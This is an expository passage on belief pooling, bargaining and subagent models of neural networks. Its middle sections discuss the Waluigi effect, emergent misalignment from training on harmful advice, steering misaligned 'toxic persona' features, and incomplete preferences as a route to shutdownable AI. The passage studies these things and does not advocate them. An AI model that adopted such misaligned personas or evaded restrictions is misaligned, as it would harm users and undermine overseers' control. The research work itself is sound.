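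Dietrich defends such refusals by arguing that unanimity can be indirectly spurious, meaning that people share a belief but hold it for conflicting reasons. This is true of Acme's blocs, since one thinks the anvil factory will be the success and the other thinks the balloon factory will. Dietrich conjectures that a group can satisfy all four conditions and the principle of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler only by adopting one member's beliefs. An agent that averages the priors and remembers the evidence can avoid this, because its beliefs do not depend only on what the parties believe now.

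Fixed belief weights also have drawbacks. If Alice always gives red a 60% chance and Bob always gives it 40%, a geometric pool with equal weights predicts 50% for every cake, however many turn out to be red, because the weights never shift toward the better forecaster. An extremely confident party can dominate the pool without a record of accurate forecasts. If Alice's odds on red are a million to one and Bob's are even, geometric pooling gives red a probability of 99.9%, while linear pooling gives it 75%.

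In geometric pooling, if any party with positive belief weight gives an outcome zero probability, the pool does too. In the frozen-lake experiment by Desai and colleagues, principal 1 gave slipping zero probability. A geometric pool with any belief weight on principal 1 would have done the same, so the agent could not have applied Bayes' rule when it slipped.

The result also depends on how finely the theorist divides the possibilities. If Acme's board pooled its probabilities for "exactly one factory succeeds" without separating anvils from balloons, it would get 5/9 instead of 1/2. Linear pooling gives 5/9 either way. Dietrich replies that people's own probabilities often change when someone describes the possibilities in more detail, so linear pooling isn't fully stable in practice either.

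Merging beliefs can also make it harder for the parties to agree to share an agent, as it did for Dai's two AIs with the safe. Pooling protects whichever party is wrong, but only if both accept it before they find out which one is wrong.

### What the parties know

Probabilities alone don't show how the parties arrived at them. Suppose Alice and Bob both started at 50% for red and are now both at 80%. If they read the same message from the baker, the robot should also use 80%, which is what both linear and geometric pooling give. But if they received independent tips, the robot should count both. Each tip multiplied the odds by 4, so the two tips together raise the odds to 16:1, or about 94%.

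Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* works out which rules suit shared and private information. If the group assigns no probabilities to the messages and tips themselves, shared information requires geometric pooling with belief weights that add up to 1, while private information requires multiplying the probabilities together, with an exponent of 1 for each person. No rule based only on the members' current beliefs can then handle both. If the group does assign probabilities to the messages and tips, geometric pooling can handle both kinds as long as everyone has a positive belief weight, but real groups can rarely list everything they might learn.

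People can even agree on a probability because each lacks information the other has. Suppose a cake is cherry red, strawberry red or green. Alice knows it isn't cherry, Bob knows it isn't strawberry, and each thinks the two remaining options equally likely. Both give red a probability of 50%, and so does their average, although their combined knowledge implies that the cake is green. Geometric pooling correctly gives green a probability of 100%, because it assigns zero to any option that either of them has ruled out. Pivato and Tchouante call such cases "complementary ignorance" and criticize the principle of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler for allowing them.

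Pivato and Tchouante also object to Dietrich's approach. They see no reason why one theorem should settle both what a group should believe, which is a question about evidence, and how much each member's wishes should count, which is an ethical question. They therefore prove separate results. The first requires the group to respect unanimity only for gambles on events like the spin of a roulette wheel, to which people with very different beliefs give almost the same probabilities. This makes the group's utility function a weighted sum of the members' utilities but leaves its beliefs open. The second applies the unanimity requirement to gambles between two outcomes that everyone ranks in the same order. If everyone maximizes expected utility, the group's probabilities must then be a weighted average of the members' probabilities, but the group can combine their utilities in any way.

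Linear pooling with fixed weights can still be enough when the news is uncontroversial. In *Consensus in Motion*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) prove that averaging and updating give the same result in either order if the group learns only about matters on which its members already have the same probabilities. In their example, three people all give a probability of 0.7 to the claim that an ageing population is straining healthcare and pensions, but they give 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 to the claim that the country needs new immigration policies. When they learn that the first claim is true, the group's probability for the second becomes 0.667 whether they average or update first. Critch's rule would also leave their weights unchanged, because all three had given the news the same probability. Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of the cake, so their case does not meet this condition.

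## Subagents modelled as probability distributions in a neural network

Geometric pooling can combine preferences as well as beliefs if each preference is expressed as a probability distribution. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* builds a theory of subagents on this idea. Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo posted it in 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They mainly ask when all the parts of a network do better together than each would alone.

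### A part as a distribution

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Lee and colleagues treat the draw as the model's action, so giving an outcome a high probability means favouring it. They take this view from active inference, a theory in which agents predict the outcomes they are trying to bring about. A hungry agent, for instance, gives a high probability to getting food.

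In this framework, part i of the network is a distribution Pᵢ that gives every outcome in a finite set a nonzero probability. Its utility for outcome o is log Pᵢ(o). The whole network is the geometric pool P of its parts, with weights β₁ to βₙ that add up to 1. Apart from a constant, log P(o) is β₁ log P₁(o) + … + βₙ log Pₙ(o), which is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The network draws its outcome from P, whereas Harsanyi's planner would always pick an outcome with the highest total.

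The logarithm comes from language model training, which maximizes the log probability of the training text. That is a good reason to score a whole network by the log probability it gives to the text it reads, but a weaker reason to score a part, as the framework does, by the log probability it gives to what the network writes.

Many networks have a structure that suits geometric pooling. The last layer computes a number called a logit for each token, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales the results into probabilities. If several components each add to the logits, the exponentials of their contributions are multiplied together, just as a geometric pool multiplies probabilities.

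But the logits do not determine the weights. Suppose one component raises the logit of token A by log 3 relative to token B. We can describe it as a part with a weight of 1/2 and odds of 9:1 on A, or as a part with a weight of 1/4 and odds of 81:1. The network behaves the same under both descriptions, so we cannot tell from its behaviour whether it contains a moderate part with a large weight or an extreme part with a small one.

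### The welfare gap

To measure whether a part benefits from the pool, Lee and colleagues define its welfare gap:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

The first term is the part's expected utility when the network draws from the pool, and the second is its expected utility when the network draws from the part's own distribution. A positive gap means the part does better in the pool. The table shows two parts with equal weights.

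| Outcome | Part 1 | Part 2 | Geometric pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9375 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.031 | 0.05 |

Under the geometric pool, each part's expected utility rises from −0.358 to −0.318. Both parts favour A, and each gives the other's second choice a very low probability, so the pool moves probability from B and C to A. Under the linear pool, each part's expected utility falls to −0.445.

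The gap also equals

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − D(P‖Pᵢ),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the example this is 0.358 − 0.277 − 0.041 = 0.040. Since D is never negative, a part can gain only if the pool is less spread out than the part's own distribution. When every part gains, the network is therefore more decisive than any of them.

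Geometric pooling is quite different from a Nash bargain. Nash's rule calculates each party's expected utility from a whole policy and then multiplies the gains, while geometric pooling multiplies probabilities separately for each outcome. If the network always chose A, both parts would have an expected utility of log 0.90, or −0.105, which is higher than either gets from the pool. The pool is therefore not Pareto-optimal by the parts' own utilities. With acting alone as the disagreement point, Nash's rule would select always choosing A. The pool is better understood as a model of how random choosers combine than as a bargain they would strike.

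The test for a gain is also stricter than in bargaining, because each part compares the pool with having sole control of the network. Alice and Bob cannot both have sole control of one robot, and either might accept a deal that gives them less than sole control would. A negative gap therefore doesn't show that a part would do better if the network broke up.

### When every part can gain

With only two possible outcomes, two parts with different distributions can never both gain. Suppose part i gives outcome A a probability of xᵢ and the pool gives it x. The welfare gap simplifies to

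Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × log[xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)].

The pool's odds on A are a geometric mean of the parts' odds, so x lies between x₁ and x₂. If the parts give A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 and have equal weights, x is about 0.79. The part at 0.6 gains 0.075 because the pool favours A more strongly than it does, and the part at 0.9 loses 0.250. If the parts favour different outcomes, the pool gives each part's favourite a lower probability than that part does, so both lose.

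This result depends on tying utility to probability. In an earlier step of the paper, Lee and colleagues let the two vary independently. Suppose one part nearly always does A but wants B, and another nearly always does B but wants A. Pooling them equally gives each what it wants half the time, so both gain.

When utility is tied to probability, linear pooling also can't make every part better off, however many outcomes there are. A mixture of different distributions is more spread out than its components are on average, so the weighted average of the parts' gaps is negative and at least one part must lose. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to choosing a dictator by lottery, since drawing from the mixture has the same effect as picking one part at random and letting it act.

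Geometric pooling with three or more outcomes can benefit every part. The proof generalizes the example in the table. Each part is nearly certain of one shared outcome, gives a small probability ε to a private alternative, and gives far smaller probabilities to the other parts' alternatives. The pool almost eliminates each private alternative because all the other parts give it so little probability. As ε shrinks, the gain from lower entropy falls in proportion to ε × log(1/ε), while the loss from divergence falls roughly in proportion to ε, so the gain exceeds the loss once ε is small enough. This works for any set of weights in which no part has all the weight.

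Other sets of parts cannot all gain, whatever their weights. Suppose there are three outcomes, and each of three parts gives a different one a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. With equal weights, the pool gives each outcome a probability of one third, and each part's expected utility falls from −0.11 to −3.08. Changing the weights helps one part at the expense of the others. The general proof shows that, for any fixed minimum weight, if the parts are certain enough of different outcomes, the weighted average of their gaps is negative whenever all the weights are above that minimum.

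### Splitting a part, and small changes

A theorist can divide one part into smaller ones without changing the network's behaviour, as long as pooling the smaller parts gives back the original and they split its weight between them. The weights are exponents, so they add up, as they do when one person enters a Nash bargain under two names. But the smaller parts don't necessarily gain when the original does.

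Part 1 in the table, for example, is an equal geometric pool of (0.908, 0.091, 0.001) and (0.826, 0.083, 0.092). If each takes half of part 1's weight, the network's distribution stays the same. The first has an expected utility of −0.312 under its own distribution but −0.381 under the network's, because it assigns C a probability of 0.1% and the network assigns it about 3%. The second's expected utility rises from −0.583 to −0.332. A compromise that benefits every part at one level of description can therefore harm a part at a finer level.

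The network's behaviour also can't show which description is right. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros is a geometric pool of any number of different parts, with almost any weights. For instance, an even choice between A and B could come from two equally weighted parts that give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, or from two that give it 0.6 and 0.4. A theorist can even choose some of the parts in advance and construct others so that the pool matches the network's distribution. So the fact that a network can be described as a pool is no evidence that it contains subagents.

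Requiring every part to gain rules out some descriptions of a distribution as a pool of parts. A perfectly even distribution fails the requirement under every description. Sets of parts that are all nearly copies of the pool also fail, except in special cases, because small gains for some parts come with small losses for others. But if one set of parts meets the requirement, so do infinitely many others, because small adjustments to the parts that cancel out in the pool still leave every part with a gain.

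Unanimous gain is stable under small changes in the network. If training moves the network's distribution from P to a nearby P′, we can multiply each part's probability for every outcome o by P′(o)/P(o) and rescale. The new parts pool to P′ with the same weights, and their gaps are close to the old ones, so the gaps remain positive if the change is small enough.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the proof changes the parts to suit the new network. It shows that some set of parts would gain after the change, but not that the original parts would, or that training would alter them in this way. Similarly, if Alice and Bob's agreement changed slightly, showing that two people with slightly different tastes would be happy with it wouldn't show that Alice and Bob would be.

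### Luigi and Waluigi

Some users have found that after a language model is trained to be helpful, it can become easier to elicit the opposite behaviour, often through role play. People who discuss language models online call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. Lee and colleagues use their framework to propose an explanation.

They describe each part by how much more it favours an outcome than it favours the network's output on average:

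vᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o) − E_P[log Pᵢ].

Luigi is a part that favours benevolent outcomes. Another part is opposed to Luigi if their values of v have a negative covariance under P, meaning that one tends to favour what the other disfavours. If each weight changes by a small amount Δβᵢ, log P(o) changes by approximately

Δβ₁v₁(o) + Δβ₂v₂(o) + … + Δβₙvₙ(o).

Suppose Luigi's weight rises by δ, but the root-mean-square change in log P is at most ε. Luigi's extra weight contributes δ‖v_L‖² to the covariance between the overall change and v_L, where ‖v_L‖ is the root-mean-square size of Luigi's v. The limit on the overall change caps that covariance at ε‖v_L‖. So if ε is smaller than δ‖v_L‖, either parts opposed to Luigi must gain weight or parts aligned with Luigi must lose it.

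Suppose Luigi assigns a probability of 0.9 to a helpful reply, Waluigi assigns 0.1 and a neutral part assigns 0.5. The table shows a starting set of weights and two ways of raising Luigi's weight by 0.1.

| Luigi's weight | Waluigi's weight | Neutral part's weight | Chance of a helpful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 66% |

To keep the network's behaviour the same, Waluigi has to gain as much weight as Luigi does. If the third part were instead a copy of Luigi, a weight of 0.1 could move from the copy to the original without changing Waluigi's weight.

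The paper also states a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposed part and no aligned part loses weight, so Waluigi must gain weight. But the paper's definition of "aligned" includes neutral parts, so no part is left to lose the weight that Luigi and Waluigi gain. The special case works only if a neutral part may lose weight, as in the table's second row. The general result does not have this problem.

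One reason to hold the network's behaviour nearly fixed is to preserve its abilities, and developers often penalize a model during fine-tuning for moving too far from its original distribution. A small limit B on the Kullback-Leibler divergence corresponds to an ε of about √(2B). Lee and colleagues also want the network to stay close enough to its original distribution to preserve unanimous gain. But developers strengthen a benevolent persona because they want the model to behave differently. If the limit allows the improvement in the third row, Waluigi need not gain any weight. The theorem also does not establish the effect that users report, that a later prompt would bring out a stronger Waluigi more easily.

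A second theorem compares ways of making a set of harmful outcomes less likely. Changing the weights can alter log P only by combinations of the parts' v functions. The better a combination separates harmful outcomes from harmless ones, the more it can reduce the probability of harmful outcomes within the same limit on overall change. Deliberately eliciting Waluigi and then suppressing it adds a new v function. Lee and colleagues prove that this allows a strictly larger reduction if the new function helps distinguish harmful outcomes in a way the existing ones cannot.

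The proof would also work with a new benevolent part that made the same distinction, so the advantage comes from having an extra means of control, whether benevolent or harmful. The calculation also leaves out the drawbacks and danger of eliciting a harmful persona first. The result is a reason to look for better means of control, but not enough to recommend this one.

Lee and colleagues describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline. It assumes a finite set of outcomes and uses approximations that hold only for small changes. "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are convenient names for components of a probability model, and these components need not match any circuit or persona that researchers could find in a real network.

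### What would move the weights?

The framework describes one step of a network's output, given the preceding text and a fixed weight for each part. In Critch's theorem, each observation changes the parties' weights by a definite rule, so we can work out whether one party will dominate. Lee and colleagues give no rule for how the weights change as the network reads or is trained. Their results show which compromises benefit every part at a given moment, but not whether the weights will stay the same.

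Their formula for small changes allows a rough calculation. If training adjusted only the weights, each observed outcome o would favour the parts with the highest v(o). Suppose Alice always gives a red cake a 60% chance, Bob always gives it 40%, and 55% of cakes are red. Training would settle at a weight of about 0.75 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob, because their geometric pool then gives red a 55% chance. Under Critch's rule, Alice would eventually take over. If 60% or more of the cakes were red, she would take over under both rules.

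Whether two parts reach a lasting compromise can depend on the learning rule. Real training also changes the parts themselves, and could make them more or less alike or remove one.

### Do trained networks contain such parts?

Researchers have found components of neural networks that behave somewhat like personas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. The feature that most strongly steered the original model towards misalignment also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to give the assistant a new persona. The paper therefore interprets the feature as a simulated character with consistent traits and calls it the "toxic persona".

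*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for similar features in four models with publicly available weights. The researchers trained versions of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and other versions on good advice in the same fields. The harmful versions gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of open-ended test questions. Compared with the versions trained on good advice, they had stronger features for manipulation, sarcasm and evading restrictions, and weaker ones for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

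The researchers then changed individual features directly. Strengthening one feature in an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%. Weakening a feature in misaligned versions of the smaller Gemma 2 9B cut their rates to about 1%. Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that some persona-like components help control behaviour.

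They are weaker evidence for the kind of parts Lee and colleagues describe. The framework needs contributions that add up at the output, but the most effective features were in the middle layers, and later layers can transform their effects before they reach the logits. How much a feature grew during training also did not predict how strongly it could steer the model, so growth is a poor substitute for a part's weight. There was also no single opposite of the good assistant. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features produced three different kinds of misaligned answer to the same prompt, including declaring a wish to be worshipped and giving rigid moral rules about gender.

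Vetter and colleagues' experiments do not test the Luigi theorem, because the harmful training changed the models' behaviour a great deal. A result in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) does not test it either. In that study, a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant reduced signs of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. This does not contradict the idea that strengthening a good persona also strengthens a bad one, because the prompt could change how the models behaved, and the researchers measured the traits the models displayed, not how easily another prompt could bring out the opposite traits.

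A direct test would strengthen a benevolent persona while keeping the model's output nearly the same, then measure any opposed personas. Some of the tools exist. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Researchers can add a vector to strengthen a trait or subtract it to suppress that trait. In one project, researchers extracted a separate vector for each end of five personality scales, so they could in principle strengthen one end and measure the effect on the other.

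Other work suggests that one persona usually dominates. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the other characters remain available but have little influence in an ordinary conversation, so the model is more like an actor with a regular role than a coalition.

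Models that reason in writing before they answer may be closer to a coalition. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) finds that these models simulate debates between perspectives with different personalities and expertise, and that the debates help explain the models' greater accuracy. According to *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), models develop more of this behaviour even when training rewards them only for accuracy. But the perspectives take turns within one text, while the parts in Lee and colleagues' framework jointly determine each token. The perspectives may also disagree only about how to solve the problem, in which case they have no conflicting interests to bargain over.

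## Parties that bargain strategically

In Lee and colleagues' 2026 framework, a part cannot misrepresent its interests, because a theorist reads them directly from its probability distribution. People who bargain can choose what to reveal, what to threaten and whether to stay, and some theorists think the parts of one agent can too.

Selfish bargaining can still lead to Nash's solution. Kıbrıs describes a 1986 result showing that when two parties take turns making offers, the outcome approaches the one with the largest Nash product as they become more patient. The result assumes that the parties know each other's utilities and cannot change what happens if they disagree.

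### Hiding caution

In Kıbrıs's tariff example, a candidate country wants a high tariff t and the European Union wants a low one. Nash's rule gives the country a lower tariff if it dislikes risk than if it is risk-neutral. Suppose the country and the Union each report their own attitude to risk. The table shows the resulting tariff.

| | Union claims 1 − t | Union claims √(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| Country claims t | 0.50 | 0.67 |
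| Country claims √t | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Whatever the Union claims, the country gets a higher tariff by claiming to be risk-neutral. If its true utility is √t and the Union is risk-neutral, the lie raises that utility from 0.58 to 0.71. The Union has the same motive, so both claim to be risk-neutral and the tariff is 0.5. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, proved more generally that if everyone knows how the parties rank the outcomes, each does best to claim the least risk-averse utility function that fits its ranking. When they divide a single good, they end up with equal shares.

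Claiming to enjoy risk would leave the country worse off. If it reported a utility of t², Nash's rule would replace the fixed tariff with a coin toss between 0 and 1. A country whose true utility is √t values that toss at 0.5, less than it would get by reporting honestly.

When there are several things to divide, a party can also lie about which it wants more. The household robot's dry and wet mornings are two such goods. If both parties report honestly, Nash's rule selects the weather-dependent plan, worth 3 to Alice and 5 to Bob. If Alice falsely claims that a clean kitchen is worth four times as much to her on a dry day as on a wet one, Nash's rule gives her every wet morning and three eighths of the dry ones. By their true utilities, that division is worth about 4.1 to Alice and about 3.1 to Bob.

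Bob can protect himself by lying too. If he claims gardening is worth the same to him in any weather, Nash's rule gives him at least half the mornings whatever Alice reports, so she cannot get more than 3. If she then reports her utilities honestly, many plans tie, including the original one.

*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that, under a class of rules that includes Nash's and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, such lies can lead to any division that a market with equal incomes could produce. In this market, the parties buy what they truly want at market prices, and neither can ask for more of a good than exists. Each of these divisions is an equilibrium of the reporting game, meaning that neither party could gain by changing its report. For the robot, they range from 3 for Alice and 5 for Bob to 4.2 for Alice and 3 for Bob. All of them are Pareto-optimal,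 so the lies change how much each party gets without wasting anything.

### Threatening the other party

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases where the parties can make threats. Each party commits to an action it will take if the talks fail. Together, these actions determine the disagreement point from which the parties then bargain.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 10 units and agree to gain equally compared with having no agreement. If both would get nothing without one, each gets 5. Bob then threatens to do something that would leave Alice with −4 and himself with −1 if they don't agree. Each now gains 7.5 from agreeing, so Alice gets 3.5 and Bob gets 6.5. If Alice replies with a threat that would lower her no-agreement outcome by another 2 and Bob's by another 3, she gets 4 and he gets 6. Here a threat helps the party who makes it whenever it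 would hurt the other party more.

Neither party has to carry out a threat if they agree. But if the talks fail, they lose 10 units in total, whereas they would have lost nothing without the threats. Each threat also works only if the other party believes it, and once the talks have failed, Bob would rather not carry his out, since he would lose by doing so. In one of Treutlein's examples, the equilibrium threats, if carried out, would leave one party with −3 and the other with 2, and neither could get a better bargain by making a different threat.

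When we treated Alice's small kitchen robot, worth 2 to her, as her disagreement payoff, her share rose from 3 to 4. Ray and Vohra (2024) distinguish disagreement payoffs from outside options, and cite work from 1989 on why a threat to leave is credible only if leaving is better for the party making it than staying. If the small robot is only an outside option, Alice's threat to leave changes nothing, because she already gets more than 2 from the weather-dependent plan. If that outside option were worth 4 to her, Bob would have to give her exactly 4 and would keep about 3.3.

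*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) applies the same treatment to groups that could leave together. Suppose three people with equal bargaining power share 12 units and get nothing if they disagree. Each gets 4. If two of them could make 7 by themselves, the division would stay the same, because they already get 8 together. If the two could make 10, they would get 5 each and the third person would get 2.

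### Reporting false beliefs

Critch's weight-shift rule also needs each party's beliefs, so the parties can lie about those too. In the single-cake example, Alice is 90% sure of red, Bob is 90% sure of green, and their starting weights are equal. If both are honest, the robot carries out their bet and Alice expects 27.

Suppose she instead claims to think the two colours are equally likely. If the cake is red, the ratio of her weight to Bob's becomes 0.5/0.1 = 5, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio becomes 0.5/0.9, which gives her a weight of 0.36, just above the 1/3 needed for the robot to share. Her expectation, by her real beliefs, is now 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob's expectation falls to 18, less than the 20 he would get if the robot always shared.

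Bargaining over the weights after the reports does not remove the temptation to lie. If the couple applied Nash's rule to the reported beliefs, with a disagreement point of 0 for both, Alice would still get 28.5 by telling the same lie.

Lying slows the growth of Alice's weight. By her real beliefs, the logarithm of the weight ratio rises by an average of 1.76 per cake if she is honest and 1.39 if she lies. No false report could make it rise faster than an honest one. But Alice wants cake, and with only one cake to divide, she has no use for weight afterwards.

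### Controlling what the agent sees

A party may also gain by preventing the agent from making an observation. In the two-cake example with 60/40 beliefs, Alice falls behind when the first cake is green. She then expects 12 from the second cake if the robot sees its colour before cutting it, but 20 if it does not. She therefore expects to gain 8 by covering the robot's camera, while Bob, given his beliefs, expects to lose 6 if she does.

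Bob has less to fear if Alice can only choose which questions the robot investigates and must choose before she knows the answers. Under Bob's beliefs, her choice doesn't change the average ratio of her weight to his. But it can still change what the robot does, as the camera example shows, so a careful agreement would specify what the robot observes and when.

Faking the evidence is more serious. If Alice secretly dyes every green cake red, she gets every cake from the second one onwards. The rule counts each red cake as a successful forecast by Alice, even if she dyed it herself. If Bob had suspected this from the start, he could have given red a high probability, and the dyed cakes would not have counted against him. The rule therefore protects a party from tampering only if that party's original beliefs allowed for the tampering.

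### When the loser can leave

Critch warns that the parties may get separate, competing machines if joint ownership is not attractive enough, and that difficult negotiations make this more likely. The theorem covers the choice between joint and separate ownership only at the start, but a party can also leave later, after its weight has collapsed.

Suppose red cakes lead green ones by ten in the long series, so the robot gives everything to Alice. Bob believes that the colours will even out and then favour him, but that it will take about 45 more cakes on average before the robot shares again. If only 20 are left, he has about a 19% chance of ever getting at least half a cake, so almost any alternative would tempt him to leave.

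The parties can allow for this when they make the deal. In the single-cake example, whoever loses the bet might be able to leave before the robot cuts the cake and get something worth 10. The robot can keep the loser from leaving by tossing a coin to decide whether to share the cake or give it all to the winner. The loser then expects 10 and the winner expects 25, so beforehand Alice and Bob each expect 23.5. That is less than the 27 they would expect if neither could leave, but more than the 20 from always sharing. If the loser could get 20 by leaving, the robot would always have to share the cake.

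A good outside option therefore limits how far the other party can dominate, but it also makes the original bet less valuable to both. A party without an outside option may still be able to interfere. If Bob can unplug the robot, he can demand some of a red cake, as long as Alice believes he would rather waste it than let her have it. Dai's two AIs would avoid this by giving everything they own to the merged AI, so the loser could not interfere.

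### A committee with vetoes

The parts of one agent can bargain like this only if they stay separate. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) gives a reason to think they might. Wentworth imagines an agent that violates the completeness axiom because it refuses to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or vice versa. The agent is not indifferent between the two, since an indifferent agent would make either swap if paid a penny.

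The agent behaves like a committee in which every member has a veto. For example, if one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, each blocks any swap that would make it worse off, but both would accept a pizza with both toppings. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The smallest number of members it needs is called the order dimension of the preferences.

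Such a committee never pays to end up back where it started. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler likewise denies that incomplete preferences are a sign of irrationality, since people can have conflicting views about goods that provide different kinds of benefit. But incomplete preferences are weak evidence that an agent has parts, because an agent may also fail to rank two options when it lacks information or has not had time to work out the answer.

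Wentworth's other example is a financial market. A market's overall purchases depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, who will never vote to redistribute it. The market's history therefore affects its choices in a way that no single utility function over its holdings can capture.

### Contracting the vetoes away

Wentworth later abandoned the view that such a committee wastes nothing. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs the debate behind this change, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets out the new argument. In its example, John and David have to share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping.

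| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto.

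Whether John and David both gain from giving up their vetoes depends on how often each kind of offer comes up. Suppose that on 30 evenings they have mushroom and can change to anchovy, and on 60 evenings they have anchovy and can change to pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, John's total utility is 120 and David's is 210. Without them, John's total rises to 210 but David's stays at 210, so David has no reason to agree.

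A random contract solves this. John gives up his veto, and a coin toss at the signing decides whether David gives up his. On average, they still have anchovy on 60 evenings, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on 30. John now expects 150 and David expects 240.

The general argument has three steps:

- Suppose the committee prefers B to A but cannot rank some option C against either of them. It can then sign a random contract that leaves C as frequent as before and replaces some of A with B, which every member prefers.
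- If the preferences contain no such trio, the options fall into groups. The committee has no preference within a group and ranks the groups consistently, so numbering the groups gives it a utility function.
- The committee therefore has a reason to keep signing contracts until it acts like a single utility maximizer.

Wentworth and Lorell note that the members must be able to make binding contracts without the negotiations breaking down. The members must also agree on how likely each offer is. If they disagree, there may be no probabilities that suit them all, although bets or insurance might help. In the simple version, the members think ahead when they sign the contract but judge each trade only by its immediate result. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this combination is odd in a person, but it makes sense if a designer or evolution sets the preferences in advance. If the members always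 think ahead, they need a contract about whole policies, because the value of holding a mushroom pizza depends on which offers are still to come.

Critics reply that an agent that thinks ahead needs no contract. If it has mushroom and knows it can change to anchovy and then to pepperoni, it can accept both changes. It needs only a rule against ending up with something worse than an option it has turned down. A short-sighted agent misses out on the pepperoni, but it doesn't know this, so it has no motive to change its preferences. Supporters of the contract argument answer that the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences anyway, because each refusal restricts what it may choose later.

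This reply refutes the claim that incomplete preferences always waste something, because the far-sighted agent wastes nothing and still has no complete ranking. It does not rule out a designer or training process that completes a short-sighted agent's preferences. The question matters in AI safety because Wentworth and Lorell's argument threatens the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems that can be shut down.

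Some choices also leave the parties nothing to trade. If John and David are stranded on an island and a boat can rescue only one of them, the one left behind cannot make up for the loss later. They may fight over the place on the boat before they agree to a fair lottery.

### Ngo's coalitions

Ngo (2024), in *Coalitional agency*, expects an agent's goals to keep bargaining as the agent becomes more intelligent. The proposal treats each goal as a part that understands its situation and tries to preserve itself. The agent also wants to make its goals simpler and more systematic, and has to bargain with the existing goals over how far to go. Outside incentives affect the goals' bargaining positions but do not settle the outcome. A crude goal that gained influence early could keep it, as some childhood goals do in adults.

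No court can enforce an agreement between someone's past and future selves. Ngo suggests that self-trust might enforce it instead, since a person who breaks promises made by an earlier self has little reason to expect later selves to keep new ones. Ngo calls the whole account speculative and concedes that it is least plausible for simple, low-level parts.

In 2025, Ngo explained why such parts might refuse to merge into one expected-utility maximizer. Suppose Alice and Bob each value every extra slice of cake equally. A maximizer of a weighted sum of their utilities either gives all the cake to one of them or is indifferent, in which case the smallest incentive decides who gets everything. A coin toss would be fair, but the loser would have a strong incentive to break the agreement. The objection is weaker if each slice is worth less than the one before. In the robot's cake example, a weighted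 sum leads to sharing when the weights are fairly equal.

Ngo's other objections don't depend on the shape of the utility functions. Alice and Bob cannot foresee every decision the merged agent will face, so fixing the weights in advance is risky. They also have to ask each other for their utilities, and each may lie. Ngo therefore wants the parts to bargain over a procedure for making decisions, and to choose one that is incentive-compatible, meaning that each part does best by following it honestly. The proposal uses a different procedure for each kind of disagreement:

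- **Beliefs.** The parts trade in a prediction market, where they profit by correcting prices that they think are wrong.
- **Actions.** The parts bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward. An auction suits plans because one part usually has to control every step.
- **Values.** The parts vote, because no later event can show whose values were right. Each part's favourite option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

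Ngo interprets Critch's theorem as evidence that bargaining parts would end up with something like a prediction market. Alice's false report shows that the weight-shift rule is not incentive-compatible as it stands. In a market, she could choose how much to bet without having to report her beliefs.

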